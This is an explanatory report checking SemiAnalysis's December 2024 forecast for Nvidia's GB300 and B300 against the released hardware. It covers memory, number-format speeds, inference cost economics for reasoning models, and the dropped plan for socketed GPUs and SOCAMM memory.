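# SemiAnalysis's December 2024 report on Nvidia's GB300 and B300

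## What did the report say about the GB300, and was the chip as described?

*Nvidia's Christmas Present* (2024) is a report by Dylan Patel, Myron Xie and Daniel Nishball on the GB300, the AI hardware that the American chip company Nvidia planned as the successor to its GB200. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry to investors and to the industry, published the report on 25 December 2024, about three months before Nvidia presented the product. Most of the technical material is free to read. The free text ends at the discussion of the price each customer would pay and Nvidia's gross margin, and only paying subscribers can see the tables on these.

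In the free part, the authors claimed that the chip would have 50% more memory and 50% more arithmetic speed than its predecessor. They expected the larger memory to sharply reduce the cost of running reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They also said that Nvidia would supply fewer finished parts for the server around the chip, and that its customers would buy and design more of the rest themselves. The claims about the chip are the easiest to check, since Nvidia has published its specifications.

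### The hardware

A GPU (graphics processing unit) does a very large number of simple calculations at once. In AI work, most of these are multiplications and additions over large grids of numbers, which Nvidia's GPUs handle with special circuits called tensor cores. Blackwell is a generation of Nvidia data-center GPUs, and Blackwell Ultra is its 2025 revision. The main Blackwell GPU is the B200, and the main Blackwell Ultra GPU is the B300. The GB200 and GB300 combine these GPUs with Grace, Nvidia's own CPU (the general-purpose processor that runs a server's ordinary software).

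Each of the two GPUs has 208 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon that work as one processor. Next to the silicon are stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which are memory chips piled on top of one another with thousands of connections to the GPU. Both GPUs use a version called HBM3E, and engineers write "8-Hi" or "12-Hi" for a stack of eight or twelve layers. The memory's capacity, in gigabytes, determines how large a model and how much working data fit next to the GPU, and its bandwidth, in terabytes per second, determines how fast the GPU can read them. Each GPU also has a power limit, which matters a great deal to data center builders because nearly all the electricity a GPU uses turns into heat that the cooling system must remove.

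Arithmetic speed is measured in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, and a petaFLOPS is a million billion of them. A speed in FLOPS means little unless the number format is given. A GPU can hold a number in 64 bits (FP64), which scientists want for simulations, or in 16, 8 or 4. Shorter numbers are less precise, but language models still work fairly well with them, and a chip can process more of them in the same time. Four bits allow only sixteen patterns, which cover a range from about −6 to 6. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) explains that Nvidia's own 4-bit format, NVFP4, works around this limit by giving every block of 16 values a shared 8-bit scale factor and applying a further factor to the whole grid. That comes to about 4.5 bits per value, which is consistent with Nvidia's statement that the format takes roughly 1.8 times less memory than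 an 8-bit one.

The GB200 uses a circuit board called Bianca, which carries two GPUs and one Grace CPU. Each server tray holds two of these boards, and a rack called the NVL72 holds eighteen trays. The rack's 72 GPUs exchange data at 1.8 terabytes per second each over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, and can work on one model as if they were a single machine. Nvidia also sells the HGX, a board with eight GPUs and no Grace, for servers with conventional CPUs. The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, very large cloud and internet companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Contract manufacturers called ODMs, such as Foxconn, Wistron and Quanta, build the machines.

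### Forecast and product

Part of the December forecast had already been published in August 2024, when Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024) wrote in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* that Blackwell Ultra would carry up to 288 GB of 12-Hi HBM3E and run up to 50% faster. The December report added details on power limits, memory bandwidth and the network card. Nvidia presented the chip in March 2025, and by the Hot Chips conference in August 2025, Tom's Hardware was reporting that companies were shipping and installing it.

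The table compares the forecast with the released product. Most of the B200 figures come from NVIDIA (2025), the company's datasheet for the first Blackwell systems. Most of the B300 figures come from *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra*, NVIDIA's description of the finished chip.

| | B200 | B300 as forecast, December 2024 | B300 as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per GPU | 192 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
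| Memory stacks | eight, 8-Hi | 12-Hi | eight, 12-Hi |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Power limit with Grace | 1.2 kW | 1.4 kW | 1.4 kW |
| Power limit in HGX | 1.0 kW | 1.2 kW | 1.1 kW |
| Network card | ConnectX-7, 400 Gb/s | ConnectX-8, 800 Gb/s | ConnectX-8, 800 Gb/s |

The memory figures are easy to verify. According to the market research firm TrendForce, SK hynix, the Korean company that first mass-produced twelve-layer HBM3E stacks, gives their capacity as 36 GB each, or 3 GB per layer. Eight of these stacks hold 288 GB. The B200 also has eight stacks, but with eight layers each, so it holds 192 GB.

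Nvidia's own article is inconsistent about the number of memory stacks. The body describes eight 12-Hi stacks, but a correction note at the end, dated 24 September 2025, refers to "the proper 12 HBM stacks instead of 8". The body is right. Twelve such stacks would hold 432 GB rather than 288 GB, and the article lists a memory connection 8,192 bits wide, which matches eight stacks of 1,024 bits each. Whoever wrote the note presumably meant twelve layers.

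Some specifications list smaller memory capacities. Nvidia's datasheet for the first Blackwell systems lists 186 GB for each GPU in a GB200 and 180 GB for each in an HGX B200. Verda's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2026), a cloud company's comparison based on Nvidia's technical documents, lists 279 GB and 270 GB for the Blackwell Ultra equivalents. Both increases are exactly 50%, so the forecast is also correct by these figures.

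Memory bandwidth did not change because a taller memory stack uses the same number of connections to the GPU as a shorter one, and each connection runs at the same speed as before, as Patel and his co-authors expected. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200 but reads it at the same rate, so reading all of it once takes 36 milliseconds instead of 24.

SemiAnalysis got only one number in the table wrong, the power limit of the HGX version. It expected the limit to rise by 200 watts, to 1.2 kW. Verda lists 1.1 kW, as does the datasheet from Supermicro (2026), which builds servers around the board. The error is small, though a server with eight of these GPUs has 800 watts less heat to remove than the forecast implied.

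SemiAnalysis was less reliable on the HGX line generally. In *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote that nothing had changed since Christmas. They then described an HGX board with sixteen single-die GPUs, packed two to a module. NVIDIA's documentation for the released board, *Components*, lists eight GPUs with 288 GB each.

The network card matters when a job needs more than one rack. NVLink connects the GPUs inside an NVL72, while traffic to other racks goes through Nvidia's ConnectX cards. Nvidia's product page for the GB300 NVL72 lists 800 gigabits per second for each GPU from the ConnectX-8, as the report forecast. Elsewhere, Nvidia lists 14.4 terabytes per second for the whole rack, twice the GB200 figure. Seventy-two GPUs at 800 gigabits per second total only 7.2 terabytes per second, so Nvidia is evidently adding the two directions of traffic together. The bandwidth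 is still double the GB200's if only one direction is counted for both.

According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia had also planned to use the ConnectX-8 in the GB200. It dropped the card because it would have taken too long to bring to market, and because Nvidia had decided against using the sixth generation of PCIe, the standard link between chips inside a server, on the Bianca board. They also noted that the new card has 48 PCIe lanes, up from 32, which allows other server layouts. Verda says the GB300's new card and a PCIe switch largely remove a detour in the GB200, where data from other racks has to cross the Grace CPU's internal network and then the link between CPU and GPU to reach its destination.

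### What "50% higher FLOPS" meant

SemiAnalysis forecast "50% higher FLOPS versus the B200" but didn't specify a number format in the free text. The gain turned out to depend on which format a buyer uses.

It also matters how one counts. Nvidia likes to quote speeds for "sparse" data, in which two of every four values are zero and the hardware can skip them. For most formats this doubles the number on paper. Patel and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that no one uses the feature and that the dense figure, which assumes no such zeros, is the one that reflects real performance. With both ways of counting and the other formats side by side, the change looks like this for one GPU in the version with Grace:

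| | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| FP4, dense | 10 petaFLOPS | 15 petaFLOPS |
| FP4, sparse | 20 petaFLOPS | 20 petaFLOPS |
| FP8, dense | 5 petaFLOPS | 5 petaFLOPS |
| INT8 (8-bit whole numbers), dense | 5 petaOPS | 0.17 petaOPS |
| FP64 | 40 teraFLOPS | 1.4 teraFLOPS |
| Exponentials | 5 trillion per second | 10.7 trillion per second |

Only dense FP4 performance rose by half, from 720 petaFLOPS for the GB200 rack to 1,080 for the GB300 rack. Nvidia's headline FP4 figure did not change because it is for sparse FP4, which the company lists at 1,440 petaFLOPS for both racks.

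To get the increase, Nvidia replaced many of the chip's 64-bit (FP64) units with units for 4-bit and 6-bit numbers, as Patel and colleagues explained in their March article. (On Nvidia's own figures, 6-bit speed did not rise.) This bears out the December claim that the B300 would be a new chip design on the same manufacturing process, TSMC's 4NP, and not just a B200 with extra memory. For people who simulate weather, molecules or aircraft in 64-bit arithmetic, the B300 is nearly thirty times slower at its peak than the B200. The change was not obvious at first, even to specialists. Tom's Hardware's launch article, *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300*, filled in missing specifications with guesses, marked as such, and gave the B300 50% more FP8 speed than the B200 and 68 teraFLOPS in FP64.

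So the forecast was correct but narrower than it sounded. A company that runs its models in FP8, the format SemiAnalysis used in December to simulate the cost of reasoning models, gets no higher peak speed from a B300. It does get more memory, and it may get some extra speed from the higher power limit. Verda notes that GPUs cannot hold their top clock speed under heavy load because they reach their power limit and slow down. With 200 more watts, the B300 can stay closer to its listed peak.

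The last row of the table records a change that the December authors did not mention in the free text, though they had allowed for unnamed "architectural enhancements". It concerns attention, the step in which a language model relates each token (a word or piece of a word) to the ones before it. The model computes a score s for every earlier token and turns the scores into weights that add up to one, by a formula called softmax:

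weight of token i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n))

Tensor cores handle the multiplications behind the scores, but separate circuits compute the exponentials, and these had hardly improved from one generation to the next. Patel and colleagues gave an example from Hopper, the generation before Blackwell. In 8-bit arithmetic, a piece of attention work there needs about 1,536 clock cycles for the multiplications and the same again for the softmax. Programmers try to run the two at once so that one hides behind the other, and in practice they never quite manage it. Faster tensor cores alone would have made the mismatch worse. In the B300 Nvidia roughly doubled the rate of exponentials, and NVIDIA expects the largest benefit for reasoning models with long texts. (Patel and colleagues put the gain over the first Blackwell at 2.5 times. Nvidia's figures give 2.1.)

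### Power sloshing

In December, SemiAnalysis attributed the extra speed to 200 more watts, changes in the chip's architecture, and system-level improvements such as "power sloshing", which means shifting power between the CPU and GPU as the work requires. The GB200 shows why this could help. A reference page by Andy Sun lists up to 2,700 watts for its two GPUs and one Grace CPU together. The GPUs can take 1,200 watts each, which leaves 300 for the CPU. The CPU often has little to do while the GPUs are busy, so a fixed division would leave part of its 300 watts unused. If the CPU needed only 100 watts, each GPU could draw another 100, provided its own limit and the cooling allowed it.

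Sloshing probably had little to do with the 50% increase. A listed peak speed is the number of tensor cores, times the clock speed, times the operations each core completes per cycle. Borrowed power can help a GPU sustain that speed, but it does not add arithmetic circuits. The HGX version is a cleaner test because it has no Grace CPU to borrow power from. NVIDIA lists 108 petaFLOPS of dense FP4 for its own eight-GPU B300 system, or 13.5 per GPU, compared with 9 per GPU for the HGX B200. That is the same 50% increase, with 100 more watts per GPU. The redesigned tensor cores seem to account for essentially all of the rise in peak speed.

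Nvidia does not mention sloshing in its technical description of Blackwell Ultra, but it does mention "power smoothing", which addresses a different problem. Thousands of GPUs in a training run start and stop work at the same moment, and the sudden swings in demand strain the electricity supply. GB300 racks store some energy and deliberately burn some to even out the load.

### Samsung's nine months

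Patel and colleagues wrote that Samsung had "no shot" at getting its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into the GB200 or GB300 "for at least another 9 months", that is, before 25 September 2025. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron all make HBM, but Nvidia only uses a supplier's stacks once they pass its quality tests. SK hynix had its twelve-layer HBM3E in mass production by September 2024, and Micron followed in early 2025. Samsung had finished developing its own version in February 2024, but it then repeatedly failed Nvidia's tests.

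Samsung's 12-high HBM3E memory was still failing Nvidia's validation in mid-2025. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Stumbles Again on NVIDIA's 12-Hi HBM3E Validation* (2025) relayed a report in June that a third attempt had failed and another was planned for September. By then Samsung was redesigning the memory chip used in the stacks. Jun Young-hyun, the head of its semiconductor division, reportedly ordered the redesign after meeting Nvidia's leadership.

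Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Passes NVIDIA HBM3E Quality Certification... Supply Resumes After 19 Months* reported on 19 September 2025, citing industry sources, that Samsung had passed and was preparing to deliver. This was six days short of nine months after the SemiAnalysis report, but the forecast was about getting into the product, and a supplier that has just passed a test has not yet shipped anything. On 10 October, SamMobile (2025) was still relaying a Korean report that Nvidia had recently stated its intention to buy. The forecast held, but only narrowly. RCR Wireless' *Samsung secures Nvidia approval for HBM3E chips* expected Samsung's near-term shipments to be relatively small because SK hynix and Micron had qualified first.

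## Does more memory make reasoning models cheaper to run?

Patel and colleagues expected the B300's extra memory to cut the cost of running reasoning models by much more than the 50% increase in memory suggests. Their evidence was a simulation of two older Nvidia GPUs, the H100 and H200, and it is convincing for those two. For the B300, the gain depends on how much of the memory the model takes up, and it nearly disappears in the case SemiAnalysis simulated.

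### How a long answer fills the memory

A language model writes one token at a time. For every token, each layer computes a "key", which is used to compute later tokens' attention scores, and a "value", which those scores weight. Keys and values don't change once computed, so the GPU stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step. The cache grows by the same amount with each token, and a reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers.

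SemiAnalysis used Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion weights (the numbers a model learns in training). According to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 126 layers, each with eight key-value heads of size 128. With one byte per number, as in FP8, the cache takes

2 × 126 × 8 × 128 = 258,048 bytes per token

or about 0.258 MB. A text of 20,000 tokens needs 5.2 GB. The weights need 405 GB, but all requests share them, while each request needs a cache of its own.

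To produce one token for a single request, the GPUs have to read all the weights from memory, which takes eight H100s about 15 milliseconds. If they serve 45 full-length requests together, they read the weights once plus all 45 caches, which takes 24 milliseconds and produces 45 tokens. This cuts the cost per token by a factor of almost thirty. So an operator wants the largest possible batch size (the number of requests served at the same time), which is limited by the memory left over after the weights.

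This applies to writing, which engineers call decode. During prefill, when the model reads the user's prompt, the GPU can process all the prompt's tokens together, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit instead (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025, *Another Giant Leap*).

### Why the H200 gained so much

The H200 is an H100 with 141 GB of memory instead of 80, and 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth instead of 3.35. Patel and colleagues simulated both with 1,000 tokens of input and 19,000 of output, roughly the pattern of OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models. At equal batch sizes, the H200 generated 43% more tokens per second for each user. It could also run much larger batches, which let it produce about three times as many tokens per second in total, at about a third of the cost per token.

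The first number is the ratio of the bandwidths, 4.8 / 3.35 = 1.43. The second is close to a rough estimate that is not SemiAnalysis's, which assumes that requests of 20,000 tokens fill the memory and that reading the memory accounts for all of the running time.

| Llama 405B at FP8 (estimate) | Eight H100s | Eight H200s | Eight B200s | Eight B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 640 GB | 1,128 GB | 1,536 GB | 2,304 GB |
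| Left after the weights | 235 GB | 723 GB | 1,131 GB | 1,899 GB |
| Requests that fit | 45 | 140 | 219 | 368 |
| Time per step | 24 ms | 29 ms | 24 ms | 36 ms |
| Tokens per second, each user | 42 | 34 | 42 | 28 |
| Tokens per second, total | 1,900 | 4,800 | 9,100 | 10,200 |

Throughput is 2.5 times as high on the H200 as on the H100. If the operator reserves a tenth of the memory for other purposes, the H100 loses a larger share of the space left after the model's weights, and the ratio rises to 2.9, close to SemiAnalysis's "~3x". The cost would fall by the same factor only if an hour on an H200 cost about the same as an hour on an H100.

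By this estimate, a buyer also can't get both benefits in full. When both chips run their largest batches, the H200 is slower for each user than the H100 because it has more data to read at every step. Most of the gain remains at equal speed, though. At 42 tokens per second for each user, eight H200s could serve about 99 users, while the H100s could serve 45.

### Why the B300 gains less

From the B200 to the B300, the number of simultaneous requests rises from about 219 to 368. But bandwidth stays at 8 TB/s, so each step takes 50% longer and total throughput rises by only 12%. Faster tensor cores wouldn't help, because the arithmetic for 368 requests would take under 10 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed. An operator who promised every user 42 tokens per second could not use the extra memory.

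The reason is easier to see in a formula. With memory M, weights W, bandwidth B and a cache of size c for each request, the number of requests is (M − W) / c and a step takes M / B. Dividing one by the other gives

tokens per second = (B / c) × (1 − W / M)

More memory helps only by shrinking W / M, the share of memory that the weights occupy. Llama's weights took up 63% of the memory on eight H100s, so adding memory could help a lot, but they take up only 26% on eight B200s. With 4-bit weights the share is even smaller, and the B300's advantage drops to 5 or 6%. The length of the text cancels out in a comparison of two machines, so longer chains of thought do not by themselves favor the one with more memory.

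SemiAnalysis's 2026 prices imply that an hour on a B300 in an eight-GPU server costs about 30% more than an hour on a B200. At those prices, generating tokens with Llama would cost more on the B300.

### Where the extra memory does help

The models of 2026 are much larger than Llama. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up about 800 GB in 4-bit form. That is over half the memory of eight B200s, but about a third of the memory of eight B300s. By the formula, the B300s should produce about 36% more tokens, roughly enough to offset their higher price.

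That is close to what SemiAnalysis found when it tested the two. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, replayed recorded sessions of coding agents, in which a model works through many turns and repeatedly calls other programs. With the same serving software, B200 and B300 servers had "quite similar" cost-adjusted performance, and the B300 could reach a somewhat higher total throughput. The match may be partly luck, since these sessions are mostly input (88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens in the median request), almost the reverse of what SemiAnalysis simulated in 2024.

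In such sessions, more memory also helps the GPU keep a session's cache between turns, while the agent waits for a program to finish or for the user to reply. If the cache is still there when the next turn starts, the GPU only has to process the new text. Otherwise, it must fetch the cache from slower memory or recompute it. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports room for 43 million tokens of cache on eight B300s and 22 million on eight B200s. The B300s have only 50% more memory but nearly twice the room for caches, because the model's weights take up the same 800 GB on both servers. The B300 server found 91% of the text it needed in GPU memory while handling 384 sessions, and the B200 server found 73% while handling 196. But the B200 server recovered nearly another 20% from the CPU's memory, which brought its total close to the B300 server's and helps explain the similar costs.

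Some models are too large for one B200 server. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, is one example, according to Quilici and colleagues. At four bits each, its weights would take 1.4 TB of the server's usable 1.44 TB, leaving little room for caches. Eight B300s would have about 760 GB left for caches. An operator can spread the model over two B200 servers, but then the GPUs have to exchange data over a much slower network.

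### What the measurements show for GB300 and B300

SemiAnalysis also runs InferenceX, a public benchmark that repeatedly tests models on many kinds of GPU and converts the results into costs using the firm's own hourly estimates. SemiAnalysis therefore produced most of the evidence on its own forecast. The rack results below come from SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, which used tests from May 2026, and its *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar*. The results for eight-GPU servers come from the SemiAnalysis dashboard as of October 2026. DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model with 671 billion weights.

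| Systems | Model, format, tokens in / out | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million tokens, B200 generation | Cost per million tokens, B300 generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 racks | DeepSeek V4 Pro, FP4, 8,000 / 1,000 | 16 | $0.07 | $0.07 |
| | | 27 | $0.28 | $0.12 |
| NVL72 racks | DeepSeek R1, FP4, 1,000 / 1,000 | 85 | $0.06 | $0.06 |
| | | 152 | $0.29 | $0.24 |
| | | 219 | $1.78 | $2.28 |
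| Eight-GPU servers | DeepSeek R1, FP8, 8,000 / 1,000 | 72 | $0.17 | $0.16 |
| | | 135 | $0.48 | $0.68 |
| | | 198 | $1.29 | $0.96 |

The second row, where the GB300 is 2.3 times cheaper, is the strongest evidence for more memory. SemiAnalysis notes that the GB300 has 1.5 times the GB200's memory and FP4 speed at 1.2 times the hourly cost, which should make it at most 1.25 times cheaper. It attributes the rest of the gap to a set-up that the GB200 lacks the memory to run, with 28 GPUs processing prompts, 32 generating answers and 3,072 requests in progress. The GB200's nearest set-ups handled 256 or 512 requests and had only eight GPUs processing prompts, so some of the gap could come from which set-ups engineers had tried and tuned.

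In the last three rows, the B300 is ahead, then behind, then ahead again as the speed rises, and nothing in the two chips would explain that. Differences in software and set-up probably matter as much here as the hardware. Software can have that large an effect, since NVIDIA reports that GB300 throughput on DeepSeek R1 rose 2.77 times between September 2025 and April 2026 on the same GPUs.

MLPerf, an industry benchmark with common rules, gives steadier results. In September 2025, NVIDIA reported that the GB300 was 45% faster per GPU than the GB200 on DeepSeek R1 when all requests were available at the start, and 25% faster when they arrived over time and users had to get at least 12.5 tokens per second. Nebius' *MLPerf® Inference v6.0*, a cloud company's account of its entries from April 2026, reports that eight B300s were 17 to 18% faster than eight B200s on the same model. These gains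 reflect the B300's faster FP4 arithmetic and softmax as well as its memory. At SemiAnalysis's prices, running the model on the newer chips would cost anywhere from about a sixth less to slightly more.

The advantage may be larger for very long texts. Bacudo (2026), in *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs*, cites Nvidia's figure of up to 1.5 times lower cost than the GB200 with 128,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output.

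### What the 72-GPU rack adds

Patel and colleagues also argued for the NVL72 racks, both GB200 and GB300, because a rack can store the model's weights once and use the rest of its memory for caches. Nine ordinary servers also have 72 GPUs, but each server needs its own copy of the model. A rack can also use the bandwidth of all 72 GPUs for the same requests. Reading Llama's weights takes 6.3 milliseconds on eight B200s and 0.7 milliseconds on 72, before counting the time the GPUs spend exchanging results. Patel and colleagues expected the racks to allow faster answers, longer chains of thought, larger batches and more parallel attempts at the same problem, from which a system can pick the best.

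By the formula above, one shared copy of Llama would raise throughput per GPU by about 32% over separate B200 servers. But sharing also weakens the argument for the GB300's larger memory. If the weights take only 3% of a GB200 rack's memory, adding 50% more memory gains about 1%. Operators rarely share one copy across a whole rack. SemiAnalysis's DeepSeek tests split the racks into groups of 4 to 68 GPUs, each with its own copy, so memory per GPU still mattered.

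The rack's larger advantage comes from how newer models work. DeepSeek R1 is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has 256 small networks called experts. Every token goes through eight of them plus one that all tokens share. If the operator spreads the experts over 32 GPUs, each GPU stores fewer experts and uses each of them for more requests, but the GPUs then have to exchange data about 120 times per token. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* puts the bandwidth for these exchanges at 900 GB/s per GPU inside the rack and 50 GB/s between ordinary servers.

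The first three rows below come from that comparison, made in May 2026. The others are from the SemiAnalysis dashboard in October.

| Systems | Model, format, workload | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million tokens, eight-GPU servers | Cost per million tokens, NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 and GB200 | DeepSeek R1, FP4, 1,000 in / 1,000 out | 25 | $0.044 | $0.044 |
| | | 125 | $0.58 | $0.15 |
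| | | 250 | $2.81 | $3.30 |
| B300 and GB300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, FP4, agent sessions | 90 | $0.029 | $0.007 |
| | | 220 | $0.166 | $0.112 |

So the rack is up to four times cheaper at medium speeds. According to a warning on the dashboard, costs for systems that use separate GPUs for reading and writing are not strictly comparable with those for a server that uses the same GPUs for both. The dashboard divides a split system's output by the number of GPUs in only one of the two groups.

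At low speeds, the full rack may be no more efficient than a few GPUs. In Nebius's MLPerf results, a full GB300 rack and eight GPUs from such a rack both processed about 8,000 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek R1. Nebius correctly presents this as linear scaling, but it also means that 72 GPUs were no more efficient than eight. On MiniMax M3, a smaller Chinese model, B200 and B300 servers were cheaper than both racks. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* attributes this to a bottleneck in the software that distributes requests and a lack of code tuned for spreading the model across many GPUs.

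### "More than 10x better" and "the only way"

SemiAnalysis wrote in its December report that the economics of the NVL72 were "more than 10x better", especially for long chains of thought, but did not clearly state what it was comparing the rack with. None of these measurements shows an improvement close to 10x over servers of the same generation.

The claim is more accurate as a comparison with the H100 and H200, but the largest numbers need some care. Finance chief Colette Kress said on NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that a GB200 rack had up to 30 times the throughput of eight H200s on Llama 3.1, explaining that the rack had nine times as many GPUs and each was about three times as fast. On DeepSeek R1, Nvidia later reported about five times the H200's throughput per GPU for the GB300, though MLPerf had not verified the H200 result. Cost is a fairer test, and SemiWiki summarizes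 a February 2026 benchmark in *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) as showing 9.7 to 65 times more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's previous generation, depending on speed. "More than 10x" was therefore about right for a buyer replacing H100s, and a good part of that gain came from 4-bit arithmetic and better software.

The report also called the NVL72 "the only way" to reach 100,000 tokens or more at high batch sizes. That claim looks too strong, even for Llama. A 100,000-token cache takes 25.8 GB, so eight B300s could hold about 73 caches, or nine per GPU, compared with about seven per GPU in a GB200 rack.

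Newer models have made the claim much weaker, because they need far smaller caches. DeepSeek's R1 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed list of numbers per token and layer instead of separate keys and values for every head. V4 Pro compresses the cache further. If eight B300s have 1,500 GB left after loading the model's weights and can hold 43 million tokens in that space, each token takes at most 35 KB, about a seventh of Llama's 258 KB. At that size, one ordinary server could keep 384 agent sessions going with an average of about 112,000 tokens each. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, many layers keep a store of fixed size, however long the text gets.

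Nvidia's rivals also have large linked systems. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, list Amazon's Trainium 3 and AMD's Helios racks as competitors that are catching up, and say Google linked its TPU chips at rack scale before the GB200 existed. The December claim that no other accelerator had switched connections among all its chips was narrower, and doesn't settle whether other designs can serve long texts cheaply. There is little shared evidence on that. According to Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, Google did not enter its current TPU in the April 2026 MLPerf round, and AMD entered no result for DeepSeek R1. In the Kimi K3 test by Quilici and colleagues, AMD's eight-GPU MI355X server, which has as much memory per GPU as the B300, did beat the GB300 rack on cost for responses that took 40 to 60 seconds.

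### Rubin

Nvidia's next GPU, Rubin, keeps the capacity at 288 GB but raises the bandwidth. Nvidia first announced 13 TB/s and later raised its target to 22 TB/s, though Chu and colleagues expected the first units to ship with closer to 20. At 22 TB/s, reading the full memory takes 13 milliseconds, compared with 36 on the B300. By the formula, that multiplies throughput by 2.75 at every batch size, which no amount of extra capacity could do for Llama on a B300. Nvidia plans a separate storage system with its own network for caches that don't fit, so that idle sessions don't have to occupy the most expensive memory in the rack.

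## What happened to the removable GPU and memory modules?

The B300 chip largely matched Patel and colleagues' description, but the circuit board around it did not. In March 2025 Nvidia showed a board with removable GPUs and CPU memory, as they had forecast, but reportedly dropped the design within weeks. The GB300 racks on sale use the GB200's layout, with the GPUs, CPU and memory fixed in place.

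### The plan, part by part

Nvidia supplies the GB200's Bianca board with all its components. For the GB300, Patel and colleagues expected it to supply only the GPU (on an "SXM Puck"), the Grace CPU and a small management controller. SXM is Nvidia's name for the plug-in modules that carry GPUs in its eight-GPU servers. The table compares this plan with a finished rack described in Lenovo's product guide.

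| Part | GB200 | GB300 as planned, December 2024 | GB300 as Lenovo sells it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | fixed to Nvidia's board | on a removable SXM Puck from Nvidia | on Nvidia's board, two per board |
| Grace CPU | fixed to Nvidia's board | separate package from Nvidia | soldered to Nvidia's board |
| CPU memory | 512 GB, soldered | removable modules, bought by the customer, mostly from Micron | 480 GB per CPU, fixed configuration |
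| Voltage regulators | on Nvidia's board | some on the Puck, many bought by the customer | not listed separately |
| Management controller for the board | Aspeed | Axiado | Nvidia part, chip maker not named |
| Switch trays and copper backplane | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia |

The two memory figures probably describe the same amount of memory. Lenovo lists four 128 GB parts for each CPU, or 512 GB, and error correction would account for the sixteenth missing from the smaller figure.

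Voltage regulators lower the supply voltage to the roughly one volt a processor runs on. At one volt, delivering 1,400 watts takes 1,400 amps, which is hard to carry through a connector without losing power as heat. That is presumably why some regulators would have stayed on the Puck, next to the chip.

The free part of the December report did not name the new board, which later reports call Cordelia. TrendForce's *SOCAMM Ignites a New Memory War After HBM* (2025), citing the Korean edition of the technology site ZDNet, says Cordelia has two Grace CPUs and four GPUs. One Cordelia would therefore have replaced the two Bianca boards in a server tray.

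### What sockets offer, and what they cost

The Taiwanese press had already reported the idea in October 2024. TrendForce's *NVIDIA May Switch to GPU Socket Design with 300 Series* (2024) relayed reports that sockets would make servers easier to repair and reduce manufacturing waste, but might lower performance. OODA Loop's *Nvidia reportedly mulls socketed design for Blackwell B300 AI GPUs* adds the reasons given by the Taiwanese outlet MoneyDJ: the failure rate of AI GPUs under heavy load, the cost of replacing motherboards, and cooling.

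If one GPU on a Bianca board fails, the operator has to replace the whole board, including a working GPU, a CPU and 480 GB of memory. Lenovo advises customers to keep at least two spare trays for every hundred in use, or about one for every three racks. With sockets, a technician could replace only the failed GPU.

The same problem arises in the factory. If soldering spoiled 2% of chips, about 6% of boards with three large chips would have a fault, as would about 11% of boards with six. A board as big as Cordelia would be expensive to build if manufacturers couldn't remove the good chips from faulty boards. Sockets would also let more companies assemble the board, because assembly wouldn't require a production line that can solder such large and costly parts.

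The main technical difficulty is speed. Each B300 sends 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and receives as much, which takes 36 lanes in each direction at 200 gigabits per second each. A solder joint is continuous metal, but a socket contact is two surfaces pressed together, and at these speeds even a small irregularity reflects part of the signal and weakens the rest. A slightly crooked module or dirt on a contact makes this worse, so a socketed board depends much more on careful assembly.

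Sockets also make cooling harder. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA GB300 To Feature Enhanced Specifications* (2025), each chip in the planned GB300 was to have its own cold plate, the metal block through which coolant flows. Separate plates allow one chip to be removed at a time, but they need more hose connections, and each connection can leak. Despite these difficulties, AMD has used a socket for its MI300A AI chip since 2023.

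### LPCAMM and SOCAMM

Grace uses LPDDR5X, a low-power memory first developed for phones and laptops, which manufacturers normally solder to the board. The December report said that the GB300 would use "LPCAMM modules", a removable type for laptops, instead of soldered memory. But the module that Micron and Nvidia showed three months later was SOCAMM (small outline compression attached memory module), a strip measuring 14 by 90 millimeters.

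Patel and his co-authors probably used the more familiar name loosely, or had an early version of the plan. TrendForce had already used the name SO-CAMM in the title of an October 2024 research report, *SO-CAMM Incorporated Since GB300 to Replace Initial On-Board Method*. They were right about the supplier, Micron, which said in a March 2025 announcement reproduced by TechPowerUp that it had developed SOCAMM with Nvidia to support the GB300.

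Grace previously came in a handful of fixed memory sizes. Removable modules let a manufacturer choose the capacity late in production without changing the whole board, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron SOCAMM Memory Powers Next-Gen NVIDIA Grace GB300 Servers* (2025).

### The reversal in spring 2025

The plan for removable modules looked settled at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2025. ServeTheHome photographed GB300 boards with Micron's modules beside the Grace CPUs, each held down by three screws. On 19 March, Patel and colleagues repeated that the GB300 "won't be sold as a board". They described the GPU module and the CPU as "pocketable", presumably meaning "socketable".

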